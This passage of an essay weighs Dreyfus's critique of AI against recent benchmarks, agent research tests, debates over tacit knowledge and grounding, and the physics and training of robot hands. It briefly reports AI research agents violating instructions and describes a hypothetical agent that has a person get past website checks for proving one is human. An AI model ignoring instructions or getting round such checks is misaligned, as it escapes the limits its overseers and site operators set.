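Sixty years later the problems are much harder. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent. Epoch corrected errors and released a revised set of 43 problems in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised set that September, according to the technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high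 wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The scores are not strictly comparable because the sets differ, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in METR's table of January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably. A success rate of one half is too low for most unsupervised work, but these tasks are far beyond the toy puzzles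 that Dreyfus thought marked the limit.

Both tests use tasks whose outcome a program can check. Dreyfus had argued that computers could not solve problems that somebody must first structure by seeing what is relevant, and scientific research is full of those. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried to test this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so that the answers could not have been in the models' training data. They gave the questions to AI agents (language models running in software that lets them write and run code), and the people who had done the original research reviewed the resulting papers.

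The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. The researchers read the full records of the agents' work and found violated instructions and several recurring failures. Dreyfus would have predicted this, but two papers is a very small sample. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so a rejection doesn't place the agents far below human researchers. The agents seem much better at carrying out a study than at judging what would make it worth publishing.

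### Was Dreyfus refuted, or half right?

People who know these results tend to read them in one of two ways. Some hold that Dreyfus was simply refuted, because systems with no body acquired fluent language and strong reasoning. Others think he was half right, because machines succeeded only after researchers gave up written rules and let programs learn from examples. The second reading makes a claim about method, which the history can test:

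| Domain | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | Machine success | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Within reach to a small extent | 1997, against the world champion | Fast search with a mostly hand-written scoring formula |
| Go | Within reach to a small extent | 2016, against a leading professional | Search guided by a trained network |
| Varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach | 2010s, with weak spots | Trained networks |
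| Ordinary language | Out of reach | 2020s | Trained networks |
| Advanced mathematics | Within reach to a small extent | 2025–26, on problems with checkable answers | Trained networks |
| Problems that somebody must first structure | Out of reach | Not yet shown in the July 2026 research test | Trained networks |

The view that Dreyfus was half right holds for the activities he cared about most, such as understanding a sentence or recognising a face. It doesn't hold for chess, where written rules and fast hardware were enough.

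Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that the if-then rules of expert systems captured only the shallowest layer of what specialists knew, whereas language models store knowledge in their adjustable numbers without anyone stating it. Cheng cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who calls this reversal "Polanyi's Revenge".

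Cheng also offers a proof that nobody could ever describe a language model completely in readable rules. Such a description would be an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models, so it cannot exist. The expert systems that people managed to write were weaker, but that is little evidence about every set of rules that anyone could write. The paper's main illustration is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His cuts depend on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the wear on the blade, and each of these affects the others. Cheng concludes that nobody could write down his skill even in principle. But engineers often write equations for variables that affect one another, so the case shows only that a list of if-then rules is a bad way to describe such a skill.

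Dreyfus can take only limited credit. He wrote in 1965 that progress on language and similar activities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. Today's language models run on digital computers, and every step is ordinary arithmetic that follows exact rules. However, none of these rules is about boxes or pens, and he had said that rules of that kind would fail. He also allowed that a digital computer might simulate a brain, so the success of simulated networks does not contradict him in principle.

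Dreyfus and his brother also doubted that neural networks would succeed without something like a human brain, body and needs. Language models have no such body or needs, yet they handle a wider range of subjects than any one person could. So Dreyfus was right about written rules but wrong about what could replace them, and those who say he was refuted are right about the need for a body.

### Can text carry know-how?

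A machine can learn from text some things that people cannot put into words, because a text can display a rule without stating it. Millions of writers put their adjectives in the usual order without being able to explain it, and a network that predicts their next word has to learn the pattern. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes this point about Collins's categories of tacit knowledge. Some tacit knowledge has clearly entered AI systems, since nobody can use ordinary language without it, but it is unclear whether current training methods can bring in every kind.

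Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a dispute between Budding, who argued in 2025 that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, and Collins and Thorne, who replied in 2026. On Davies's definition, roughly, a system knows a rule tacitly if a single internal structure that can be described as being about something is used in every case the rule covers, rather than a separate memorised answer for each. Davies had denied that neural networks could meet this condition. Collins and Thorne think that collective tacit knowledge is held by communities, and Collins had argued in 2018 that deep learning is good at matching precedents but does not acquire social understanding.

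The two sides may be addressing different questions. Budding asks what goes on inside a model, and researchers can look for the structures she describes. Collins is concerned with membership of a group whose practices keep changing, and a model trained on last year's text may well miss what scientists in a laboratory have since agreed in conversation. However, his account of interactional expertise gives some reason to expect that a machine exposed to enough of a community's language would talk like a member.

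A language model may even be able to make some know-how explicit. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a method in which a model analyzes experts' decisions in different situations, infers the knowledge behind them, and writes it out as steps for novices. The Dreyfus brothers saw that specialists asked to state their rules for an expert system fall back on the ones beginners use. If the method works widely, it will avoid this problem by inferring the rules from what experts do.

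Knowledge that comes from having a body is a harder case. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) describes spatial perspective and bodily experience as still difficult for language models. It proposes words like "this" and "that" as a test, since the choice between them can depend on where the speaker is standing.

Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, ran a more direct test by having a language model drive a robot. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI describes as trained on text and images, received still pictures from a camera on a small two-wheeled robot and replied with one command at a time, such as "advance 2 seconds" or "turn left 10 degrees". The task was to find a toy penguin and touch it. The model succeeded in four of five trials and failed in the other when the robot got stuck against a table leg that it had no sensor to detect. In a harder version,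 the robot had to knock the penguin over. The model succeeded in two of five trials, partly succeeded in one and failed in two.

Some of the model's behaviour suggests a grasp of space. When the robot drove forward and the penguin went out of view, the model inferred that the toy was now to the left and turned that way. After one collision it backed up to check whether the penguin had fallen, found it still standing, and struck again. But it also lost sight of the penguin and set off after a different one across the room, a mistake that a toddler might not make.

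Ten trials with one model and a toy are thin evidence, and Spinelli and Martins call the study exploratory. Still, the results are hard to explain unless GPT-5.1 had learned something usable about objects and movement from text and pictures. What it had learned was closer to planning than to sensorimotor skill. The robot stopped, took a picture, waited for a command and moved again, much as the Stanford Cart did, though far faster. The task did not require the continuous adjustment that a person makes when carrying a full cup.

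### The case that models do not understand

Some critics accept nearly all of this and still deny that language models understand what they write. They start from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up word after word without learning what any of them means. At some point, symbols have to connect to things other than symbols. Kadambi and colleagues argue that human language connects to the world through the body, and that models, which have never been warm or hungry, deal with "heat" and "hunger" only as statistics. When someone at dinner asks where the salt is, a listener registers how far away it is and how to hold the shaker, and prepares to pass it. Kadambi and colleagues think none of this happens in a model. They also hold that models lack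 an internal state that matters to them the way blood sugar and temperature matter to an animal.

In Shakeri's version of the argument, a model can assign 60 per cent to one interpretation of a situation and 40 per cent to another, but it cannot recognise that some situations require commitment instead of a probability, because it has nothing at stake. Shakeri accepts that machines perform the tasks, but asks what they are doing when they perform them.

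These arguments are strong if understanding means having the relevant experience. Nobody has shown that a language model feels warmth, and reading about warmth is unlikely to produce the feeling. But on this definition, a model's lack of understanding no longer predicts much about what it will fail to do. A language model can explain that someone asking about the salt wants it passed, even though the model has no arm to pass it with. Dreyfus's own claim was easier to test, because he held that a machine without human needs and a human body would keep missing what matters in ordinary situations.

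Ma and Narayanan accept that symbols need grounding but deny that this requires a body. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict signals, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding and that the other three need only an environment that responds consistently, which can be digital. For example, a program that writes code, runs it and detects a crash learns something about the consequences of its actions. They imagine an agent that earns money online by selling software and data work, and that has a person carry out its instructions when a website requires proof of being human.

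This conclusion depends heavily on the list of four properties, which doesn't include physical skill, and Ma and Narayanan say that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They also concede that physical intuition may require a body, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because it is hard to build a digital world as rich as the physical one. Still, the example of code is a good answer to the claim that models deal only in words. Many current systems act on computers and get results back, so the dictionary argument doesn't apply to them in the same way.

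Language models use human language without a humanlike body, so the claim that a speaker needs one has failed. But the models learned from people with bodies, so they are not evidence that language could have arisen without bodies. Dreyfus may still be right that we have the concept of a chair because of how our knees bend. Collins was closer to the truth when he held that an individual could learn such concepts from other people's talk, although he did not expect machines to do so. The claim that reasoning requires a humanlike body has failed for chess, for mathematical problems with definite answers, and for much of programming. It has not clearly failed for deciding which questions are worth asking, although the agents' rejected papers don't show that lacking a body was the problem.

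## Why is handling objects hard for a machine?

The robot that GPT-5.1 steered only had to bump into a toy penguin, so it hardly mattered how hard it pushed. To pick the penguin up, it would have needed a hand that gripped firmly enough to hold the toy without crushing it. Most useful physical work involves this kind of handling. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI (2026) that manipulation is the core unsolved problem in robotics and accounts for more than 90 per cent of the potential value.

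### What changes at contact

While a robot's hand moves through empty air, the forces on it come from its own weight, inertia and motors. Engineers can measure these in advance, so they can predict where a command will send the hand. When the hand touches a table, a new force appears almost at once, roughly F = kx, where x is how far past the point of contact the hand has been commanded to move and k is the combined stiffness of the hand and the table. If k is 10 newtons per millimetre, a one-millimetre error that would be harmless in the air changes the force by 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

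Roboticists have a remedy called force control, in which the robot regulates how hard it presses as well as where its hand goes. Scott Kuindersma, a roboticist who recently left Boston Dynamics, explains it in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) with a robot arm that writes on a whiteboard. Software makes the arm behave as if a spring and shock absorber were attached to it. The spring is soft in the direction of the board and stiffer along its surface, so the pen keeps a steady pressure and still draws accurate lines. Engineers have known how to do this for more than forty years, but the method requires a lot of information about the robot, its surroundings and the task. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot starts without information about where the surfaces are or which of them will give way.

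At each place where a finger could meet an object, the two may be apart, touching without slipping, or sliding, and the object moves differently in each case. Four fingers with one possible contact each therefore allow 81 combinations (3 to the power of 4). A hand turning a nut between its fingertips passes through several of these combinations, and a small error can leave it in the wrong one.

Many objects change shape when a hand picks them up. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a wooden block, but a crude model of a towel that tracks a 30-by-30 grid of points needs 2,700. Understanding AI compares a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water, which all behave differently when lifted.

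Finally, the hand blocks the camera's view. *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, uses the example of a medicine bottle. Cameras can find the bottle, but once the hand closes around it, they cannot directly sense whether it is secure, bending or starting to slip. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* reports that Boston Dynamics put palm cameras in an earlier hand for its humanoid robot Atlas. These help while the hand approaches an object, but no camera outside the finger can see the surface where the finger presses on the object.

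### One grasp in numbers

Suppose two fingers hold a 0.3 kg glass from opposite sides. Gravity pulls it down with a force mg, which is 0.3 × 9.8, or about 2.9 newtons. Friction holds it up. The friction at each finger can't exceed μF, where F is how hard the finger presses and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the two surfaces grip each other. Two fingers can therefore support at most 2μF, and the glass stays put only if

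2μF ≥ mg, or F ≥ mg/(2μ).

If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5, each finger must press on the glass with at least 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each finger needs about 7.4 newtons, two and a half times as much. The wet glass weighs almost the same and may look almost the same to a camera.

A robot that assumes the coefficient of friction is 0.5 might add a 50% safety margin and press with 4.4 newtons. If the glass is wet, the fingers can support only about 1.8 newtons of its 2.9-newton weight. The glass then accelerates downwards at almost 4 metres per second squared and slides five centimetres in about a sixth of a second. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would take about five in that time.

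A robot that always pressed as if the glass were wet could hold a sturdy tumbler but might crush a weaker cup. Suppose a thin plastic cup of the same weight collapses at 6 newtons. If it is dry, any force between 2.9 and 6 newtons will hold it safely. If it is wet, any pinch strong enough to stop it slipping will crush it, so the robot has to notice this and do something else, such as put a hand under the base.

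These minimum forces are for a glass that is not accelerating. Accelerating it upward at 2 metres per second squared adds about a fifth, and 200 millilitres of water raises the wet minimum to about 12 newtons. Popular Science quotes Karl Price, an engineer who works on Atlas, as saying the goal is "to apply as little force as possible while maintaining a stable grasp". To do that, a robot has to find out how slippery the object is while holding it.

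### Crossing a room and inserting a key

A robot crossing a room can often be ten centimetres off course without hitting anything, and it can correct the error on the next step. Putting a key in a lock leaves much less room for error. If the key's blade is 25 millimetres long and the slot is 0.2 millimetres wider than the blade, the key has to be positioned to within a fraction of a millimetre and straight to within about half a degree.

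Judging from videos, the roboticist Benjie Holson guessed that robots trained on human demonstrations were precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, because the robot can pinch, pull and look at the result, but 50 to 150 times too coarse for this key.

People's aim isn't accurate to a fifth of a millimetre, so someone unlocking a door touches the key to the lock near the slot, slides it until the tip drops in, and lets the sides of the slot straighten it. This works because the hand feels the edge and gives way. A stiff robot arm that keeps pushing towards a slightly wrong position will jam or bend the key.

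One way round the problem is to move slowly. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compared it in Quanta Magazine to moving a chair with a car, which a driver can do quite precisely at low speed. A moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed, so an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms carries 2 joules into a collision at one metre per second, but only 0.02 joules at a tenth of that speed. This is partly why Atlas moves very slowly when it grasps car parts and gracefully when it touches only the floor.

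### Why a backflip is easier

In the summer of 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in Beijing, beating Usain Bolt's world record. The fastest robot at the previous year's event had taken more than 20 seconds. Humanoids had also performed backflips on Chinese television that February. Yet Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that "something as simple as picking up a Coke can" is very difficult.

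Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explained in the same article that dancing is simpler because "the floor doesn't do anything". A stage is hard and flat, and it stays still when a robot pushes on it. The only complicated moving thing is the robot, and its builders know its weight, joints and motors, so they can write a realistic simulation for it to practise in. Robots now learn most of these feats this way. A backflip needs powerful motors and quick balance, but it involves few unknowns. There are more unknowns in picking up a drinks can, which may be full or empty, wet or dry, and moves as soon as a finger touches it.

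Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the weakness of this kind of training the "blind gymnast" problem, according to the Hindustan Times. The robot performs its routine like a blindfolded gymnast, and looks impressive until it meets an unexpected kerb, wall or small child. Moving across a known floor is easier for robots than handling objects, but they can still fail on unfamiliar ground. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that his company's humanoid could not reliably handle every staircase or doorway.

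Better motors also made walking easier. Sangbae Kim of MIT recalled that when researchers tried learned movements on robots with conventional motors, the robots broke whenever they made a mistake. His motors give way a little on impact, so a robot can make mistakes without breaking. This protection is harder to build into a finger, which has much less room for motors.

### Human touch

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), takes these figures from a review of early work by Roland Johansson. Merkel cells respond to gentle pressure and help people feel shape and texture, while Ruffini endings detect when the skin stretches. Meissner corpuscles pick up the tiny vibrations an object makes when it begins to slip. Sensors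 in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

Johansson found that people judge what an object is made of, predict the force they will need, and quickly adapt if they were wrong. A person can therefore pick up a wet glass without knowing its coefficient of friction.

He also filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. He then numbed her fingertips with an anaesthetic and asked her to do it again. She failed many times to pick up a match from the box, and couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table. She went back to the box, straightened the matches, got hold of one and fumbled as she tried to turn it the right way round. This time she took about four times as long.

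She could still see, plan, and feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, so the difference came from the numbness in her fingertips. The films show one person doing one task, and she had no time to get used to the numbness, so the factor of four may not apply to other people or tasks. She did light the match in the end, which suggests that fingertip touch makes a person much faster and surer, but that at least some fine tasks are possible without it.

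### Brooks's argument against learning from video

Brooks wrote his essay after two makers of humanoid robots, Figure and Tesla, announced that they would train their robots on videos of people using their hands. He thinks this won't make the robots dexterous, however much video the companies collect.

Neural networks have succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language by learning from large amounts of data. Rodney Brooks argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognisers break sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineers who had worked out what a listener needs to hear. Convolutional networks, which recognise the same pattern wherever it appears in a picture, copy a structure that physiologists found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people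 invented to communicate with readers elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so Brooks concludes that videos of hands leave out the information the hands were using.

He also doubts that companies are teaching robots the right thing. Most train a robot to go directly from what its sensors detect now to its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

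Brooks has a commercial stake in the question, since he runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he writes that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over. The history is the weaker part of his argument. It rests on three cases, and since about 2020 networks with much less built-in structure have matched convolutional ones at labelling images when they had enough data. His point about missing information doesn't depend on the history. A video of a hand gripping a glass with 3 newtons of force looks much like a video of one gripping it with 10. Flattened fingertips and dented paper cups give some clues about force, but the clues are faint and the hand often covers them.

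### Robots that manage without touch

The best evidence against Brooks comes from robots that use cameras and simple two-jaw grippers. In September 2025 Holson published a list of 15 tasks that he thought would push the limits of robotics, though an eight-year-old could do most of them. They included opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Brooks cited the list to show how far robots still had to go. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of the tasks. Holson called the result "wild".

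The robots failed about half the time and were four to ten times slower than a person at almost every task. The woman with numb fingertips slowed down by a similar amount, but the robots may have been slow for other reasons. They had also learned from people operating them remotely (teleoperation), not from videos of human hands. The company recorded 176 successful examples to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. These recordings include the commands sent to the robot's motors, which a video of a person lacks. So the results are good evidence that a robot can do some delicate jobs without a sense of touch, but they don't show that Figure and Tesla can teach robots to do so with video.

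Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how far robots could get without other sensing. But she thought even an "internet-sized" collection of movement data would probably not be enough, because people feel the forces resisting them when they open a bottle.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, blames the software, pointing out that existing robots are "incredibly capable" when a person operates them remotely. This is a good test because it changes only what controls the machine. However, the operator has handled objects for a lifetime and can often guess from a picture how heavy or slippery something is. A program that learns from recordings without force data may never acquire that ability.

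A robot can also get some information about force from its motors. In the motors that Kim developed, the current is nearly proportional to the force, so the robot can estimate how hard a joint is pushing without a separate sensor. Boston Dynamics reported promising early results on fast tasks with a new Atlas hand that relied on joint sensing alone, according to Pplware's *Por que motivo a nova mão do robô humanoide Atlas não tem*. Joint sensing is closer to what the woman could still feel than to the touch of a working fingertip.

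Brooks is probably right that a robot can't learn to insert keys or open bottles well from videos of movement alone. His further claim, that robots need a sense of touch richer than any laboratory has built, is less certain, because nobody knows how many jobs robots could do with just cameras and joint sensing. Kuindersma thinks useful humanoids will certainly need force control, though not for every useful task.

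### Why robot hands are hard to build

Most industrial robots have nothing like a human hand. The most common gripper is still one with two parallel jaws, developed in the mid-1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Warehouses also use suction cups, and packaging has become softer partly because suction cups grip soft packaging easily. Brooks wrote that nobody had yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

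Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, a survey of the field, compare the main designs:

| Design | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two-jaw gripper | Easy to control; grips in the same way each time | Can do little to move an object within the hand |
| Hand with several jointed fingers | Can turn objects over, use tools and hold things at many points | Has many more joints to control; needs better sensing and training examples |
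| Soft hand | Moulds itself to the object, so it tolerates errors | Hard to model; hard to tell exactly where and how it is touching the object |

A jointed finger has to be strong, small and sensitive, and these requirements conflict. A smaller motor generally produces less turning force. Gears can multiply that force, but they also make the finger harder to move by pushing on it. A gear ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies the turning force by up to 100, but it multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the fingertip, by 100 squared, or 10,000. If such a finger hits a table, it barely gives way, and the gear teeth take the shock. Friction in the gears also keeps small contact forces from reaching the motor. A designer can put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, as human tendons do, but cables stretch and break.

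Atlas's hand has to lift heavy parts and also survive when the robot knocks it against a table or falls over, as Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist Meet Karl* said of the previous hand. In the new hand it unveiled in October 2026, the company put powerful motors in the joints, according to KultureGeek's *Boston Dynamics redessine la main d'Atlas pour préparer sa production*. A technician can replace each motor unit separately, and the company is preparing to make up to 100,000 hands a year. The joints move when something hits them, which spares the gears, according to Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026).

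The new hand is about the size of a large human hand and has three fingers and a thumb. Its joints can move in 13 independent ways, called degrees of freedom, up from seven in the old hand. Before the engineers left out the little finger, the company's chief technology officer had them spend a day with their own little and ring fingers taped together. They decided that a fifth finger wasn't worth three more motors, which would have added cost, bulk and more parts that could fail. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs the company's work on robot behaviour, called hands "a ruthless design trade-off", as quoted by Lee (2026) in *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*.

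곽 (2026), citing the technology outlet The Information, reported that Tesla was struggling to assemble the hands and joints of its Optimus humanoid robot as it tried to increase production. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that most of the difficulty in designing the robot is in the hand.

Chinese manufacturers have done most to bring down the price of robotic hands. In September 2026 Unitree introduced a five-fingered hand, the Dex5-S, for 39,900 yuan, roughly a twentieth of the price of European hands that cost over 100,000 euros. It can use scissors, open cans and play the piano. LinkerBot, also Chinese, makes about 5,000 hands a month, according to Humanoid Guide's *China’s humanoid robot hands race targets useful manipulation*. LinkerBot's founder says that a hand is a hundred times harder to make than a humanoid robot, because it has to move ten times more precisely in a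 tenth of the space. The founder sells hands and may be exaggerating, but the lack of space is a real problem.

A robot hand's price and its ability to play the piano are poor guides to how long it will last. Reflex, a robotics company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Hindustan Times. A wire that bends once every two seconds for 16 hours a day would reach that number in just under two years.

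### Do the best robot hands match human hands?

The same Hindustan Times article claims that the best robot hands "now match, or surpass, the dexterity of a human hand". If dexterity means range of movement, this is nearly right. A human hand has 27 degrees of freedom, and the hand 1X made for its household robot, Neo, has 25, according to 中村 (2026), in *現実世界と向き合うための「手」に注目するロボット企業たち*.

But dexterity also involves adjusting to an object during handling, which requires sensing and control. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, said in the same article that robot hands cannot match the sensitivity of human ones. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch and feel small differences in temperature between objects. Xinhua's *From robotic arms to dexterous hands* (2026) reported that a Chinese robot hand had sensed a feather landing on its palm. Using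 such a signal to correct a grip many times a second, on an object the robot has never held, is a further step.

The videos of the new Atlas hand show the gap between what a robot hand can physically do and what software can make it do. Atlas moved two golf balls around in one hand by itself, but an operator controlled it remotely when it used a drill, according to Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas’ın yeni ellerini tanıttı* (2026). The drill video is good evidence that the hand can make the right movements, and the golf balls are evidence that software can control it, at least with two hard, round and identical objects. Nathan Lepora, a professor of robotics at the University of Bristol, thinks that engineers are already solving the problem of building such hands, but he said that nobody knows how to get robots to use them as people do, according to HuffPost's *China quiere resolver uno de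 los principales problemas de la robótica*.

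## How do robots now learn physical skills, and is data the shortage?

Engineers used to write by hand the software that chooses a robot's movements. Now they mostly train neural networks, either on recordings of people doing a task or on the robot's own attempts. Both approaches need data about physical action, which is much scarcer than text, and many roboticists think this shortage is the main limit on what robots can do.

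### Learning by imitation

The most common kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. A person remotely operates the robot to do a task such as folding a towel, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands. A network then learns to predict the command from the images and positions, much as a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. When its predictions are good enough, the network takes over from the operator, predicting each new command from the latest images and positions.

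Skilled operators make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. A small error puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings. Its next prediction is likely to be worse, which takes it further from what was recorded. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem around 1990 at Carnegie Mellon, when he trained a network to steer a van by copying a human driver. The driver stayed in the lane, so the network had no examples of getting back into it. Pomerleau shifted the recorded images sideways, as if the van had drifted, and paired them with the steering that would correct the drift.

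As with the Stanford Cart's twenty steps, a longer task leaves more chances to go wrong. Suppose a network sends ten commands a second and makes one bad move in a thousand. The chance of at least one bad move is about 18 per cent in a 20-second task, which takes 200 commands, and about 70 per cent in a two-minute task. This hardly matters if the robot recovers at once. In the worst case it never recovers, and a mistake spoils every step from then on. If the task has T steps and the error rate is ε, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

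ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

For the 20-second task, this gives about 20 spoiled steps, compared with 0.2 for a robot that recovers immediately. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of spoiled steps. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon, proved in 2010 that errors in imitation learning can grow this way.

One remedy is to let the network control the robot while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. The corrections become new training examples. Another is to make fewer decisions. A robot that the Toyota Research Institute trained in 2025 plans 16 small movements at a time, carries out the first eight and then plans again from fresh images. The 0.8 seconds between images is fine for spreading a tablecloth, but a wet glass that began to slip could fall before the robot planned again.

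### Practice in simulation

Reinforcement learning needs no operator. The network starts with more or less random movements, and a program scores them, for example by adding points for distance walked and deducting points for falls. Training makes high-scoring movements more likely, and the cycle repeats. A real robot would wear out long before it learned to walk this way, but a computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. Engineers also vary the simulated robot's weight, the friction of the floor and the delay in the motors. If a network can control the simulated robot under all these conditions, it can probably control the real one too.

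This works well for walking and backflips, where only the feet touch anything and the floor stays still. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that it works poorly for manipulation because changing contacts, tiny deformations and friction are very hard to measure and model accurately. A simulation can therefore look realistic and still get the physics wrong.

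At a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, a simulator that places the fingertip half a millimetre too deep adds 5 newtons of force that would not exist in reality. Each finger needs less than that to hold the dry 0.3 kg glass, so a robot could learn a grip that holds the glass in simulation but drops it in a kitchen.

Simulated practice can still teach some manipulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the real hand then solved a Rubik's Cube. It succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts, and in 20 per cent for the hardest scrambles. OpenAI had varied the simulated physics widely, but the training produced only one skill with one object.

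### From an instruction to a movement

A network trained only to imitate people folding towels can do nothing else. Vision-language-action models start from a network that has already learned from images and text, so it can do things like connect the word "cup" with pictures of cups. Google built the first, RT-2, in 2023 by training such a network further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. RT-2 took a camera image and an instruction and produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second.

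Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, has 3.3 billion adjustable numbers and is much faster. It turns an instruction into movement as follows:

1. The network receives the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl".
2. The part that was pretrained on images and text converts these into lists of numbers that represent the scene and the request.
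3. A smaller part starts with a block of random numbers and adjusts it in several passes, until it forms a plausible sequence of movements for the next second.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, and the network starts again with new images.

Starting from random numbers helps because people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators reached to the left of a vase and half to the right, a network that predicted the average movement would hit the vase. Different random starts instead lead to one route or the other. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. Physical Intelligence later used a successor, π0.6, for the household tasks on Benjie Holson's list.

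### What pretraining adds

The most careful test of pretraining for robots is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The researchers pretrained networks on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of their own tasks. For each test task, they compared a specialist network trained only on that task with a pretrained network given extra training on it (fine-tuning). On some tasks, they also tested the pretrained network without fine-tuning.

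Toyota's testers ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the latter figure according to *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI report (Rivière and Denain, 2026). Testers can easily bias a real trial by accident, for instance by laying out the objects more neatly for a favoured network. Toyota's testers therefore did not know which network was in control. The networks ran in random order, and the testers used an overlay on the camera picture to put every object back in the same place.

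In simulation, pretraining made little difference on familiar tasks under ordinary conditions. The fine-tuned network was clearly better than the specialist on 3 of 16 tasks. When the researchers changed the scenes so they no longer matched the training examples, it was clearly better on 10 of 16. The pretrained network without fine-tuning did about as well as the specialists in simulation, but worse on real robots under ordinary conditions.

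Pretraining helped more with difficult tasks that were missing from the pretraining data. When the task was to set a breakfast table, a specialist trained on all the demonstrations never completed it, and a pretrained network fine-tuned on 15 per cent of them did better. Across five difficult simulated tasks, pretrained networks needed less than 30 per cent of the demonstrations to match the specialists.

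These results are good evidence that broad experience makes a robot quicker to train and harder to confuse. They are a poor measure of how reliable such robots are, because Toyota deliberately chose tasks hard enough to make success rates low. Fine-tuning could also go wrong. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, one fine-tuned network left the robot in its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. After the trials, the researchers found a mistake in how they had prepared the pretraining data, which may have made the pretrained networks perform worse.

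In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence describes a simpler comparison on Holson's tasks. It fine-tuned π0.6 on less than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks, and on average the robot got 72 per cent of the way through the tasks. An ordinary image-and-text model, fine-tuned without the robot pretraining, completed none and got 9 per cent of the way. The company sells robot models and does not report any blind trials, but the difference is very large. It suggests that in late 2025 pretraining on pictures and text alone was not enough for a model of this kind to do these tasks.

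### Practice on real robots and in learned simulators

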